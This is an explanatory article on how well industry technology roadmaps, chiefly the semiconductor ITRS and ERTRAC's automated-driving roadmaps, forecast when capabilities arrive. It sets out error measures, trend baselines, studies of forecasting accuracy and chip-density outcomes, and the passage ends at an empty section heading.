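# How reliable industry technology roadmaps are as forecasts of when capabilities arrive

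## What an industry roadmap is and how its dates are agreed

An industry technology roadmap is a published document in which many organisations in one industry agree on which technical capabilities should exist by which dates. Its core is usually a table or chart with years along the top and the values or systems expected for each year below, such as the width of the finest line on a chip or the kind of road on which a car can drive itself. Engineers from the companies concerned write most of it, with suppliers, university researchers and sometimes public authorities. The term "consensus roadmap" distinguishes it from a single firm's plan.

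Industries write roadmaps because their work is divided among companies. A chip factory uses machines and materials from many suppliers, and a machine that prints finer lines is of little use if the coatings, etching equipment and inspection tools for those lines arrive three years later. A shared date gives every supplier the same target. Chip makers have the longest record of writing roadmaps. The US trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), issued national roadmaps in 1992, 1994 and 1997. It then joined with its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to produce the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), first published in 1999. The European Road Transport Research Advisory Council (ERTRAC) has published roadmaps for automated driving since 2015.

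### Target, requirement and forecast

How well a roadmap predicted anything depends on whether its entries were targets, requirements or forecasts. A target is a value or date that an industry commits to aim for, whatever the chance of reaching it. A requirement is a value that one component must reach for the rest of the plan to work. A forecast states what its author expects to happen, ideally with a probability.

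A single cell in a roadmap table can be read as a forecast, a target or a requirement. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) lists a half-pitch of 90 nanometres for memory chips in 2004, where half-pitch is half the spacing of the chips' metal lines. As a forecast, this means that manufacturers will be producing such memory in 2004. As a target, it means that the industry will try to. As a requirement for makers of etching equipment, it means that their equipment must be able to handle 90-nanometre lines by that year, or the schedule fails. If manufacturers don't produce the chips that year, the forecast was wrong, but the target may still have been worth setting.

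The editors used all three meanings. In the 2001 foreword they wrote that the document predicts the industry's main trends over 15 years, and also that it is a reference document of requirements. The introduction sets out targets for shared research, and a note to the tables refers to "current best estimates of introduction timing". The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2011) describes the work as "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a way to show where research should focus, but allows that the targets could reasonably guide forecasts as long as a manufacturing solution or an acceptable workaround was already known. That condition is a useful rule for scoring the tables.

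The year at the head of each column is a "year of production", and the definition of that term has changed. In 2001 it meant the year in which two companies had each reached 10,000 parts a month. By 2011 it meant the year in which the first leading company brought the technology to production, with no required monthly volume. Under both definitions, the date marks a capability's first arrival, not its general use. The second company sometimes follows the first by much more than the ideal three months, so the choice of definition alone can change how late a roadmap appears to have been.

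### The 1992 workshop

*International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes how the first US roadmap came about. Spencer and Seidel both worked at SEMATECH, the research consortium of US chip makers, and Seidel chaired one of the working groups, so this is a friendly account by participants.

The 1992 roadmap grew out of a more aggressive plan. In April 1991, nearly 100 people from industry, universities and government met in North Carolina to discuss whether the United States could have a 0.12-micrometre manufacturing process, fine enough for a one-gigabit memory chip, by 2000. That was roughly one generation ahead of forecasts at the time. The participants took this as their target and worked backwards from it to draw up a schedule, called MicroTech 2000. Many in the industry thought the schedule was technically possible but wondered whether moving that fast would pay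 for itself. The SIA then took over the work, and its technology committee, under Gordon Moore of Intel, replaced the single goal with a survey of what the industry would need for each of the next five chip generations, out to 2007.

The organisers first set up committees to frame the exercise. The groups wrote a draft, which they called a "strawman", and revised it with their members. Before the meeting, they circulated a new version with the open issues marked.

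In November 1992 about 200 people met in Irving, Texas, for three days and split into 11 technical working groups. One covered lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light, and another covered interconnect, the metal wiring between transistors. Others covered packaging, factory systems, or chip design and testing. No group could settle its numbers alone. The lithography group, for example, had to know what the interconnect and materials groups were assuming. The groups therefore alternated between separate and joint sessions until they reached consensus or the final general session began, where participants debated the roadmap in an open forum.

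The working groups took the headline dates from a table of overall characteristics that continued the historical trend, with features shrinking from 0.5 micrometres in 1992 to 0.10 in 2007. They mostly worked out what each speciality would have to deliver for the table to hold. They treated cost the same way, allowing up to 35 percent of the cost of processing a wafer for lithography, 25 percent for metal layers and etching, and 5 percent for measurement. The agreement of 200 experts is therefore weaker evidence about the year 2007 than it looks, because they agreed on what a given schedule would require, and nothing in Spencer and Seidel's account suggests that anyone asked them how likely the industry was to keep it.

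### 1994: the pace nobody could agree to change

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip grows by a constant factor in each fixed period. The organisers of the 1994 update put it at a factor of four every three years, or a doubling every 18 months. The ITRS editors still used 18 months in 2001, but roughly 24 by 2011. Over the 15 years that a roadmap covers, quadrupling every three years multiplies the number of components by 4⁵, or 1,024, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 2^7.5, or about 181.

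In 1994 many experts doubted that the existing pace could last another 15 years. A slower schedule would have required agreement on when the slowdown would start and how steep it would be, but Spencer and Seidel report that "no expectation or algorithm for slowing was agreed upon". The coordinating committee therefore framed the workshop around the existing pace, which took the tables down to 0.07 micrometres in 2010.

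There were reasons to extend the past trend. Researchers had already shown a working transistor close to that size, Spencer and Seidel saw no fundamental limit in the way, and a plan meant to coordinate suppliers needs a schedule. But the dates are hard to use as evidence about timing, because the table would have been the same if everyone had expected the trend to continue or if most had expected a slowdown but each a different one. The 1994 dates are close to a trend baseline, which is a forecast made by extending the past rate of improvement without adding any judgment, and they don't reflect the experts' doubts.

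The meeting itself also left little room to reopen the question. Almost 300 people came to Boulder, Colorado, for only one day, because the working groups, now eight, had settled their chapters beforehand. The chairs presented summaries and the audience debated them. Spencer and Seidel, who advocated the method, conceded that a roadmap is out of date and "by definition, incorrect" as soon as it is written.

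### Red cells and disclaimers

By 2001 the ITRS involved 839 experts, more than half of them from chip makers, in 12 subject groups across five regions. Each region sent one or two delegates per subject to an international group, and these groups met three times during the year. A central committee still drew up the overall tables. The 2001 ITRS explained that working groups tend to become conservative about their own detailed requirements, and that the overall tables supplied a "top-down business incentive" to balance that tendency. People who must deliver a component do have reason to promise less than they can do, so some correction may have been sensible, but this one pushed only towards more ambitious values.

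The editors used colour to mark how solid each number was. A white cell meant that manufacturers already had a solution and were refining it, a yellow cell meant that a solution was known but needed development, and a red cell meant that nobody knew a manufacturable solution. The 2011 edition also marks interim workarounds. According to the editors, the experts behind a red cell could believe either that the industry would reach the value eventually, perhaps late, or that it would never reach it, because progress would stop or some workaround would make the number irrelevant.

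In 2011 the ITRS editors added that red numbers "are only meant as warnings" and are not targets. In both editions they called it a serious mistake to treat every number as on its way to implementation regardless of its colour. Most of the red areas in the 2001 edition began within five years. Scoring that edition without looking at the colours means counting, as forecasts, values that the people who set them did not know how to reach.

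According to its disclaimer, the ITRS is for "technology assessment only", without regard to commercial considerations about individual products or equipment. The 2011 edition therefore states that taking part does not commit any company to meeting the industry-wide targets, and that nobody should use them as a basis for legal claims in commercial disputes.

### How ERTRAC writes its roadmaps

ERTRAC is an advisory body of vehicle makers, suppliers, research institutes and public authorities. In 2014 it set up a task force of experts from its member associations, who drew on existing documents and projects to produce the *Automated Driving Roadmap* (2015). Further editions followed in 2017, 2019 and 2022. Four people, from the carmaker BMW, the truck maker Volvo Group, the supplier Bosch and the Austrian motorway operator ASFINAG, led the working group for the last two editions. A team of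 18 named experts drafted the 2022 edition. ERTRAC published a draft of the *Connected, Cooperative and Automated Mobility Roadmap* (2021) on 30 September 2021, took outside comments until the end of November, and issued the final version (2022) in February.

The disclaimer to the final version describes the roadmap as "a broad consensus from a diversity of stakeholders" and says it does not commit the European Commission, any national or local authority, or any single member of ERTRAC. The charts contain little information about confidence. In 2015 the task force declined to estimate how likely the various development paths were and left that to later versions. For the fully automated car it offered "only a rough time estimation", a phrase the working group repeated in 2019. The 2015 document was a request for funds as well as a schedule. It closes with proposals for EU research projects,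 most with an expected budget of 15 to 30 million euros.

The meaning of the bars on ERTRAC's charts has also changed. In 2015 the charts showed "deployment paths". The charts in ERTRAC's *Connected Automated Driving Roadmap* (2019) show "development paths", and their dates refer to levels 7 to 9 on the nine-step scale of technology readiness that EU research programmes use. These levels run from a prototype demonstrated in its operating environment (level 7) to a system proven there (level 9). The roadmap describes this as ready from a technology perspective, which is some way short of being on sale to the public.

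### Driving levels and operating conditions

The milestones on these charts are levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. The engineering society SAE International defines them in its standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which first appeared in 2014. The main break is between levels 2 and 3, because from level 3 up the system does all the driving while it is engaged, including watching the road. The examples below come from the 2019 ERTRAC roadmap.

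| SAE level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver drives; the system only warns or briefly intervenes | Lane departure warning |
| 1 | The system handles either steering or speed | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | The system handles both; the driver watches the road | Traffic jam assist |
| 3 | The system drives; the driver must take over on request | Traffic jam chauffeur, on motorways up to 60 km/h |
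| 4 | The system drives and needs no rescue by the driver within its set conditions | Highway autopilot up to 130 km/h, during which the driver may sleep |
| 5 | The system drives wherever a human could | Private car that handles any trip from A to B |

Waymo's driverless cars are the familiar example of level 4 automation today. Božović (2026) starts with them to explain the remaining step in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*.

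Describing a capability takes both a level and the conditions in which it applies. According to Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, the levels apply to features rather than vehicles, and one car may have several features at different levels. Each feature has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work. The domain can be as small as ERTRAC's example of a single fixed route on low-speed streets, in temperate weather and daylight. A shuttle that runs without a driver on that route is at level 4, and so is a car that drives itself at 130 km/h across a motorway network. "Level 4 by 2024" could therefore come true many years earlier or later, depending on which domain the reader has in mind. Only level 5 has no such limits, which makes it the clearest milestone on the chart and by far the hardest to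 reach.

### Two kinds of consensus

Chip makers and ERTRAC set their dates in broadly similar ways. A small group framed the roadmap, specialists filled in its parts, and a wider circle commented. Each roadmap was then published with a disclaimer that left every participant free not to follow it. Neither procedure required anyone to give a probability for a date.

The ITRS and ERTRAC roadmaps differed in who took part. The ITRS drew on hundreds of experts, most of them from the firms whose factories would have to meet the schedule or from those firms' equipment suppliers. ERTRAC's 2022 team had 22 named members, including people from three vehicle makers, three large suppliers, research institutes, consultancies and associations. None came from a robotaxi company, so even a broad consensus among the members could leave out the firms most likely to reach the capability first.

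Chip milestones are also easier to check. A half-pitch is a length that an engineer can measure on a finished chip with a microscope. Even so, by 2011 the ITRS editors had stopped using "technology node", the label for a generation of chip manufacturing, because memory and processors no longer shrank at the same rate and one number could not describe both. An entry such as "urban and suburban pilot, level 4" leaves far more unspecified, including the city, the weather, the number of vehicles, and whether a remote operator may help.

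Unlike finer features on chips, automated driving also depends on changes to traffic law. ERTRAC wrote in 2015 that governments would have to adapt the Vienna Convention on road traffic, or their reading of it, before drivers could use level 3 systems, and that UN rules on steering and lighting needed amendment too. Its 2022 edition still made levels 3 and 4 on motorways conditional on regulation, and described international approval and traffic rules for level 4 in cities as "almost completely missing". The law still matters under the 2019 definition of the dates as technical readiness, because a system can hardly be proven in traffic where the law keeps it off the road. The first global technical regulation on automated driving systems was formally approved only in June 2026, according to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026), almost eleven years after ERTRAC's 2015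 roadmap.

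## How to score a roadmap against outcomes and against a simple trend

There are several ways to score a roadmap's record, and they can give different impressions of the same milestone. One invented example can illustrate them all. In 2010, delivery drones in regular service can carry a five-kilogram parcel 10 kilometres. That year an industry group publishes a roadmap that gives 2016 as the date for reaching 80 kilometres. The 2013 edition moves the date to 2017, and the 2016 edition moves it to 2018. The first regular 80-kilometre service starts in 2019.

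### Four measures of error

In the formulas below, P is the year of publication, F the forecast year and A the actual year. V₀ is the value at publication (10 kilometres) and V the forecast value (80 kilometres). The subscripts 1 and 2 mark an earlier and a later edition.

| Measure | Formula | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
| Timing error | A − F | 2019 − 2016 = 3 years late |
| Waiting-time ratio | (A − P) / (F − P) | 9 / 6 = 1.5 |
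| Growth-rate error | ln(V/V₀)/(A − P) − ln(V/V₀)/(F − P) | 0.231 − 0.347 = −0.116 a year |
| Slippage per calendar year | (F₂ − F₁) / (P₂ − P₁) | (2017 − 2016) / (2013 − 2010) = 0.33 |

The timing error is the easiest measure to read, but it counts a three-year delay the same on a four-year forecast as on a twenty-year one. The waiting-time ratio corrects for that. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exact, and 1.5 means the wait was 50% longer than forecast.

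The growth-rate error suits milestones on a scale that rises or falls at a fairly steady rate. Going from 10 to 80 kilometres takes three doublings. The group expected a doubling every two years, but it took three. An error that looks small as a rate can be large when measured in years. According to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, energy models projected that solar costs would fall by 2.6 percent a year, but they actually fell by about 15 percent. Costs halve in 26 years at the projected rate and in a little over four at the actual rate.

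Anyone with two editions can calculate slippage before the milestone arrives. A slippage of 0 means the forecast date has not moved, and a slippage of 1 means it moves back a year for every year that passes, so the remaining wait never gets shorter. If slippage stays constant at s, the full wait will be 1/(1 − s) times the wait first forecast, which for the drone is again 1.5. In practice, authors may leave a date alone until it is nearly due and then move it by several years, so low slippage early on is only weak evidence that the date will hold.

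### What counts as arrival

The drone was three years late if arrival means regular service. Suppose a prototype had already flown 80 kilometres over a closed airfield in 2014, such drones went on sale in 2022, and by the end of 2026 they still carried less than a tenth of rural parcels. The milestone was then two years early as a demonstration, six years late as a product, and at least ten years late if arrival means carrying a tenth of rural parcels. If the roadmap said only that drones "will deliver parcels" over that distance, its supporters and critics can each choose the definition that favours their view.

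Forecasts are often worded too loosely to score clearly. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which this came true depends on whether "wide access" means access for thousands, millions or billions of people.

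Definitions can also change after publication, as the ITRS's "year of production" did. It is safest to score each date by the definition in the edition that gave it. A changed definition can hide slippage too. If the drone group had cut the parcel from five kilograms to two in its 2016 edition, it could have kept the old date even though the plan had slipped.

### Milestones that have not happened yet

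Some milestones will be overdue and still unmet on the day of scoring. Their final timing error is unknown, but it is at least the time from the forecast date to the scoring date, so the record should include them with that minimum.

Leaving out milestones that haven't happened yet makes a roadmap's record look better than it is. Suppose ten milestones were due in 2020, and by 2026 six have happened, with errors of 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 years. The average error for those six is 2 years and the median is 1.5. The other four are at least six years late, and including them raises the average to at least 3.6 years and the median to 4. The median is exact because those four will have the largest errors whenever they happen. This makes the median a better summary than the average, as long as fewer than half the milestones have yet to happen.

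Scoring only the milestones that have been reached distorts results most for recent roadmaps. A milestone due in 2024 and reached by 2026 can be at most two years late, but it may have been many years early. Almost any recent roadmap scored this way will therefore look accurate or even pessimistic.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study commissioned by Muehlhauser, checked 435 forecasts made ten or more years ahead and concluded that they were as likely to be too early as too late. But Mullins could calculate a timing error only where the event had happened, which left 236 forecasts. The analysis also excluded 12 outliers, all of them events that came more than 23 years late. Some of the other missing forecasts concerned steady states, for which lateness has no clear meaning, so they shouldn't all be counted as delays. Still, the even balance of early and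 late describes forecasts that eventually came true, and is poor evidence that long-range forecasts in general have no optimistic bias.

### Hit rates in studies of old forecasts

Most retrospective studies report a hit rate, the share of forecasts that came true in time. Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event came within 30 percent of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years. This is equivalent to a waiting-time ratio between 0.7 and 1.3, so the drone forecast would fail. Of the 435 forecasts, 152 (35 percent) succeeded. Among technology forecasts alone, 47 of 128 (37 percent) did.

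The hit rate hardly varied with the horizon, at 34 percent for ten-year forecasts and 36 percent for those over 20 years. The margin allowed grows with the horizon, reaching nine years for a 30-year forecast, so equal hit rates would be expected if errors in years grew in proportion to the horizon. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study by the same group that also covered shorter forecasts, found that the horizon did affect accuracy.

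The choice of forecasts affects the results as much as the scoring rule does. Open Philanthropy picked the documents, partly for their analytical rigour, and 16 of them supplied forecasts. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts and could verify 435. For most of the rest, it lacked time or good enough information about the outcome, so the sample probably leans towards things that some agency counts. Forecasts from quantitative trends scored best, at 48 percent, while expert judgement scored 16 percent. But half of the 80 trend forecasts came from a single UN study of urban and rural population, and nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The size of cities is easier to forecast than the date of an invention, so the gap may be due more to subject than to method.

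The statistics don't support Mullins's further claim that every method beat a random guess, which would have succeeded 21 percent of the time. The test could show only whether a method did significantly worse than guessing, so passing it doesn't mean a method did better. Expert judgement scored 17 percent once the outliers were removed, which is below the random guess. Muehlhauser did not find the random-guess comparison convincing either.

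Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, used a looser rule to score 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely before the end of the century. Fewer than half qualified as good and timely, even though choosing only very likely innovations should have made for a high hit rate. In computers and communication, about 80 percent qualified. Any innovation that arrived by 2000 counted as on time, so the score shows whether innovations arrived but gives very little information about when.

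These hit rates don't measure how hard the forecasts were. Computing had already improved steadily for decades, so getting some of the 80 percent right may have required only assuming that the improvement would continue.

### The trend baseline

A roadmap date can be accurate because its writers knew something the past trend didn't show, or because the quantity was changing steadily and extending that trend would have given a similar date. Comparing the roadmap with a trend line based only on data available when it was published helps to distinguish the two.

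Suppose the drones' range had grown from 2.5 kilometres in 2003 to 10 in 2010. That is a doubling every three and a half years, so three more doublings would take until the middle of 2020. Service began in 2019, a year and a half before the trend date and three years after the roadmap date, so the trend gave the better forecast for this milestone.

When roadmap writers simply extend the trend, as the organisers of the 1994 chip roadmap did, the roadmap's dates and the trend's dates are nearly the same, so comparing them can't show any expert skill. The scorer also has to use the trend's rate as people measured it at the time, which matters for Moore's law because its stated pace has changed.

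Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how far off such lines usually are. Their model treats the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average change per year and n(t) is a random shock. A shock is permanent in this model, so a bad year moves the whole later path and the technology does not catch up afterwards. To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond took the latest value and added τ times the average change over the previous m years. When they allowed for uncertainty in the slope, the expected squared error came out roughly proportional to

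K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The τ comes from shocks that pile up along the way. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the slope, an error that every further year of extrapolation repeats. With m = 5, the bracket equals 10 at five years, 30 at ten and 100 at twenty. The typical error is the square root, so it roughly triples between five years ahead and twenty.

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula for forecast errors by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at a past date and checking the result against what followed. Of 66 technologies, ranging from transistors to Japanese beer, they kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They based each forecast on five yearly changes in cost, and made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. The squared errors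 were about double what independent shocks would produce, but the model fitted well once it allowed for good years tending to follow good years. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than the trend.

Dividing these cost errors by the yearly rate of improvement gives a rough error in time. In Farmer and Lafond's data, transistor costs fell by about 39 percent a year and solar module costs by about 10 percent. Their estimates imply that a ten-year forecast made from the full record would typically miss the date by about two years for transistors and seven for solar modules. Transistor costs were more erratic, but they fell so steeply that even a sizeable error in cost meant only a small error in time.

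The test favours extrapolation in one respect, because Farmer and Lafond used the full record to decide which technologies to drop. The 13 they dropped include nuclear power and crude oil. A forecaster at the time could not have known which trends would fade. The results therefore apply to technologies that went on improving.

The exact form of the trend seems to matter less. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. Wright's law, under which costs fall as cumulative production grows, performed best, but Farmer and Lafond describe it as roughly tied with a generalised Moore's law, under which costs fall over time. In the hindcasts of *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. New technologies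 with short records are harder to project. For equipment that makes hydrogen by electrolysis, *The structure of technological learning* shows that several defensible models give materially different projections from the same learning rate, so a scorer should choose a model before looking at the outcome.

### Experts against trend models in energy

Muehlhauser complained that old forecasting exercises rarely allow a comparison with any baseline. Energy costs are an exception. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts from experts and from models with actual costs in 2019. The experts gave a central estimate and a range of likely costs in structured surveys called elicitations. The four models extrapolated from past costs, using a trend over time or with deployment. CORDIS's *How reliable are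 forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, an EU summary of the research, lists the six technologies covered: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two types of electrolysis cell. No forecast looked more than ten years ahead.

A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain the outcome nine times in ten. The models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' central estimates were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. When Meng and colleagues produced forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower, which is more likely a sign of overconfidence than of better information.

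Experts and models nevertheless erred in the same direction. In five of the six cases, costs fell further than the central forecasts. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because policy and markets had changed across the whole energy sector. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from CMCC, one of the institutes involved, the researchers caution that six related technologies in one period can't establish that models are better in general. The result is still a good reason to start from the trend and ask experts why they depart from it.

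Extending a simple trend can also produce a poor forecast, as it did for wind power. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* reports a learning rate (the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative output doubles) of 35 to 46 percent for onshore wind over five recent years, two to four times the long-term rate. Most experts had not expected this, and a forecaster who extended the long-term rate would have missed it too.

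A trend baseline also needs past measurements of the quantity being forecast. These exist for the half-pitch of memory chips, so chip roadmaps can be scored against both outcomes and a trend. "Level 4 in urban traffic" is a threshold with no earlier values to extend. Most of ERTRAC's milestones are like this, so they can be scored only on timing error, waiting-time ratio and slippage.

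## Chip density: dates that were met, beaten or missed

The 1992 US roadmap opens with a table of forecasts in three-year steps from 1992 to 2007, so every date in it has now passed. One workshop approved every line, and the headline figures followed historical trends, but the forecasts were not equally accurate. The industry reached the feature size forecast for 2007 three or four years early, and the memory chip forecast for the same year about 11 years late.

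The ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) has the best record of actual production dates. The dates come from makers of dynamic memory (DRAM), the main working memory of computers. A generation counted as in production only once customers had approved the product. The forecasts below are from the table that Spencer and Seidel reprint.

| Line | Value in 1992 | Forecast for 2007 | Outcome | Timing error |
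|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest feature | 0.5 µm | 0.10 µm | 2003 or 2004 | −3 to −4 years |
| Logic gates per chip | 300,000 | 20 million | Room for them on an ordinary chip by 2003 | −4 years or more |
| Dynamic memory per chip | 16 megabits | 16 gigabits | 2018 | +11 years |
| Area of a memory chip | 132 mm² | 1,000 mm² | 139 mm² in 2003, with no growth planned | Never happened |
| Wafer diameter | 200 mm | 200 to 400 mm | 300 mm from 2001, never 400 mm | Depends on how one reads the range |

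### Smaller features, on time and then early

The first two feature-size dates were right. According to the National Academies' *Defining a Decade* (1997), most leading manufacturers were using 0.35-micrometre technology in 1995. Memory makers reached 0.25 micrometres in 1998. They reached 0.18 in 2000, a year early, and 0.13 in 2002, whereas the table listed 0.12 for 2004.

The last step is less certain, because in 2003 the ITRS editors did not yet know whether that year's memory chips measured 100 or 110 nanometres (0.10 or 0.11 micrometres). They expected 90 nanometres during 2004. The wait from 1992 was therefore 11 or 12 years instead of 15, a waiting-time ratio of 0.73 to 0.80. The roadmap's error was zero for the first six years, through 1998, and then grew with each generation.

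### Why memory per chip came late

A 16-gigabit memory chip went into volume production in January 2018, when Samsung announced one for graphics cards. Finer features should have made it possible sooner, but a chip's capacity is its density multiplied by its area, and the two moved in opposite directions.

Density was slightly ahead of the 1992 plan. The table's figures for capacity and area imply about 0.6 gigabits per square centimetre in 2004 and 1.7 in 2007. In the 2003 ITRS tables, a one-gigabit chip in volume production has an area of 139 square millimetres, which gives a density of 0.77 gigabits per square centimetre. Under the 1992 plan, chips would have reached that density late in 2004, over a year later.

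Chip area hardly grew. The 1992 participants expected memory chips to become more than seven times larger, but memory is a commodity, and smaller chips are cheaper because more fit on each wafer. By 2003 the editors aimed to keep volume chips below 140 square millimetres indefinitely. In 1999 a printing machine could expose at most 800 square millimetres at once, and the editors considered only 704 affordable, so the forecast chip of 1,000 square millimetres would not have fitted. Calling that forecast late would be misleading, since manufacturers had good reason not to make such a chip.

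The features arrived three or four years early, but density gained less than half of that, and the reason is the layout of the memory cell. The area of a cell is

cell area = a × f²

where f is the feature size and a measures how tightly the designers have packed the cell. The 1992 figures imply a value of a little under 4 for 2007, assuming that cells cover 63 percent of the chip, as in the 2003 model. In 2003 the actual value was 8. That year the editors moved the target of 6 from 2003 to 2008, and replaced a target of 4 in 2011 with one of 5 in 2016. Printing ran ahead of the plan while cell design fell behind it.

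The error in memory capacity persisted in later editions. In *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1997), the Semiconductor Industry Association expected volume production of 16-gigabit memory in 2009. The 1999 edition gave 2011, and the 2003 edition gave 2015. The chip was 12 years away each time, so the date slipped by one year per calendar year. The columns for distant years are up to three years apart, so the exact match is partly luck. Over the same years, the same editors moved the dates for feature sizes, the roadmap's best-known forecasts, earlier, so a reader who assumed that memory capacity was following the same trend would have been wrong.

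### Logic gates and wafers

A logic gate is a small circuit, typically of four transistors, that performs one elementary operation. The 1992 table allowed 1,250 square millimetres for the 20 million gates it forecast for 2007. By the ITRS figures, a gate in 2003 took up about 6.5 square micrometres including the space around it, so 20 million gates needed about 130 square millimetres. The National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) gives a higher density for the same generation, 25 million gates per square centimetre, which would reduce the area to 80 square millimetres. Processor makers therefore had the forecast number of gates at least four years early, on about a tenth of the forecast area.

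The score for the wafer line depends on how its entries are read. The entry for 1998 is "200/400", and the later ones are "200-400". Read as a range, the forecast was correct, because manufacturers began to build up production on 300-millimetre wafers in 2001. If it meant that 400-millimetre wafers would be in use by 1998, it was 28 years overdue in 2026, and nobody now expects that size because the next one planned after 300 millimetres was 450. Two years after the workshop, the 1994 update specified 300 millimetres for the generations due in 2001 and 2004, and that more specific forecast was right.

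### MicroTech 2000 was two years off at every step

MicroTech 2000, the plan that preceded the 1992 roadmap, makes a good comparison because it set earlier dates for the same features.

| Smallest feature | MicroTech 2000 | 1992 roadmap | Reached by memory makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 µm | 1993 | 1995 | 1995 |
| 0.25 µm | 1996 | 1998 | 1998 |
| 0.18 µm | 1998 | 2001 | 2000 |
| 0.12 µm | 2000 | 2004 | 2002 (0.13 µm) |

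MicroTech 2000 correctly predicted the intervals between chip generations, with three years for the first step and two for each of the next two. Its dates were two years early throughout, and slightly more for the last generation, since the chips of 2002 had not quite reached 0.12 micrometres. Part of the gap arises because the plan aimed for engineering samples and early production, which come before the volume production that memory makers reported. The 1992 participants kept to three-year steps, and their dates were more accurate until 1998. For the last generation, the outcome was about midway between the two schedules.

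The plan's other goal, a one-gigabit static memory chip (SRAM) by 2000, was much further off. Static memory is faster than dynamic memory but needs six transistors for each bit. In the ITRS tables for 2003, each cell takes up about 2 square micrometres, including overhead, so a gigabit would have covered roughly 2,100 square millimetres, three times the affordable printing area. On the editors' projections, such a chip would first have fitted within that area in 2008. The feature size was thus two or three years late, and the memory chip it was supposed to make possible was late by at least eight. The 1992 roadmap's date for the chip, 2004, was also too early.

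### From a three-year to a two-year cycle

Each new generation of chip manufacturing shrinks features to about 0.7 times their previous size, so two generations halve them. Features shrink by 10.9 percent a year if a generation takes three years and by 15.9 percent a year if it takes two. On a two-year cycle, each generation puts chipmakers another year ahead of a three-year schedule.

The table below shows how successive editions moved their dates. Memory makers reported the first two dates in the last row. All the other dates are forecasts, except the 1999 date for 180 nanometres in the 1999 and 2001 editions, which the editors at the time considered already achieved.

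| Edition | 180 nm | 130 nm | 100 nm | 70 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 |
| 1997 | 1999 | 2003 | 2006 | 2009 |
| 1999 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2008 |
| 2001 | 1999 | 2001 | 2003 | 2006 |
| 2003 | 2000 | 2002 | 2003 | 2006 |

The change began with the 1997 edition, in which the Semiconductor Industry Association reported that products with 250-nanometre features were already shipping, a year ahead of the date in the 1994 edition. It also reported that leading companies had moved towards a two-year cycle as their market grew. Those companies treated the roadmap's dates as targets to beat. The editors expected much of the document to be "inaccurate and obsolete within two to three years" and regarded this as a measure of its success.

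They nevertheless assumed that the faster pace would be temporary. The 1997 edition returned to three-year steps from 100 nanometres onwards, because nobody knew which printing method would work at that size. During work on the 1999 edition, the editors discussed moving 130 nanometres to 2001 but left it at 2002. The 2000 update, *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, moved it to 2001 in all three of its scenarios, each with a three-year cycle after that. The update's tables used the most aggressive scenario, also called the "best case opportunity", and the 2001 edition kept its dates.

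Data collected in 2003 showed that memory makers had reached 130 nanometres in 2002. The 1994 edition had put this two years too late, the 1997 edition one year too late, the 1999 edition in the right year, and the 2001 edition one year too early. The 2001 editors were wrong even though they had the most information and the date they gave was the year they published.

Their mistake came partly from how they defined arrival. The 2003 editors explicitly required customers to have approved the product, and the 2001 editors had not. Without that requirement, 250 nanometres arrived in 1997 and 180 in 1999, each a year earlier than with it. The cycle was faster under both definitions, but some of the acceleration that the editors saw in the late 1990s came from counting chips that customers had not yet approved.

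The 2001 edition's assumption that the pace would slow again held up better for memory. Extending the two-year cycle from that edition's starting point would have put 65 nanometres in 2005, but its forecast was 2007. Samsung began volume production of memory in a 60-nanometre-class process in 2007, so expert judgement seems to have been more accurate here than the trend baseline. This is only one case, and "class" is a loose description of size. Judged by the same chips, the 1994 forecast of 0.07 micrometres (70 nanometres) in 2010 was about three years too late.

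The editors were still moving other dates earlier in 2005. In *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005), Bob Doering of Texas Instruments, a member of the roadmap committee, described that year's draft as "significantly more aggressive than previous versions" on several measures of size. The dates in any one edition from this period were likely to change, and the dates for feature size and memory capacity were likely to move in opposite directions.

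### What a node name measures

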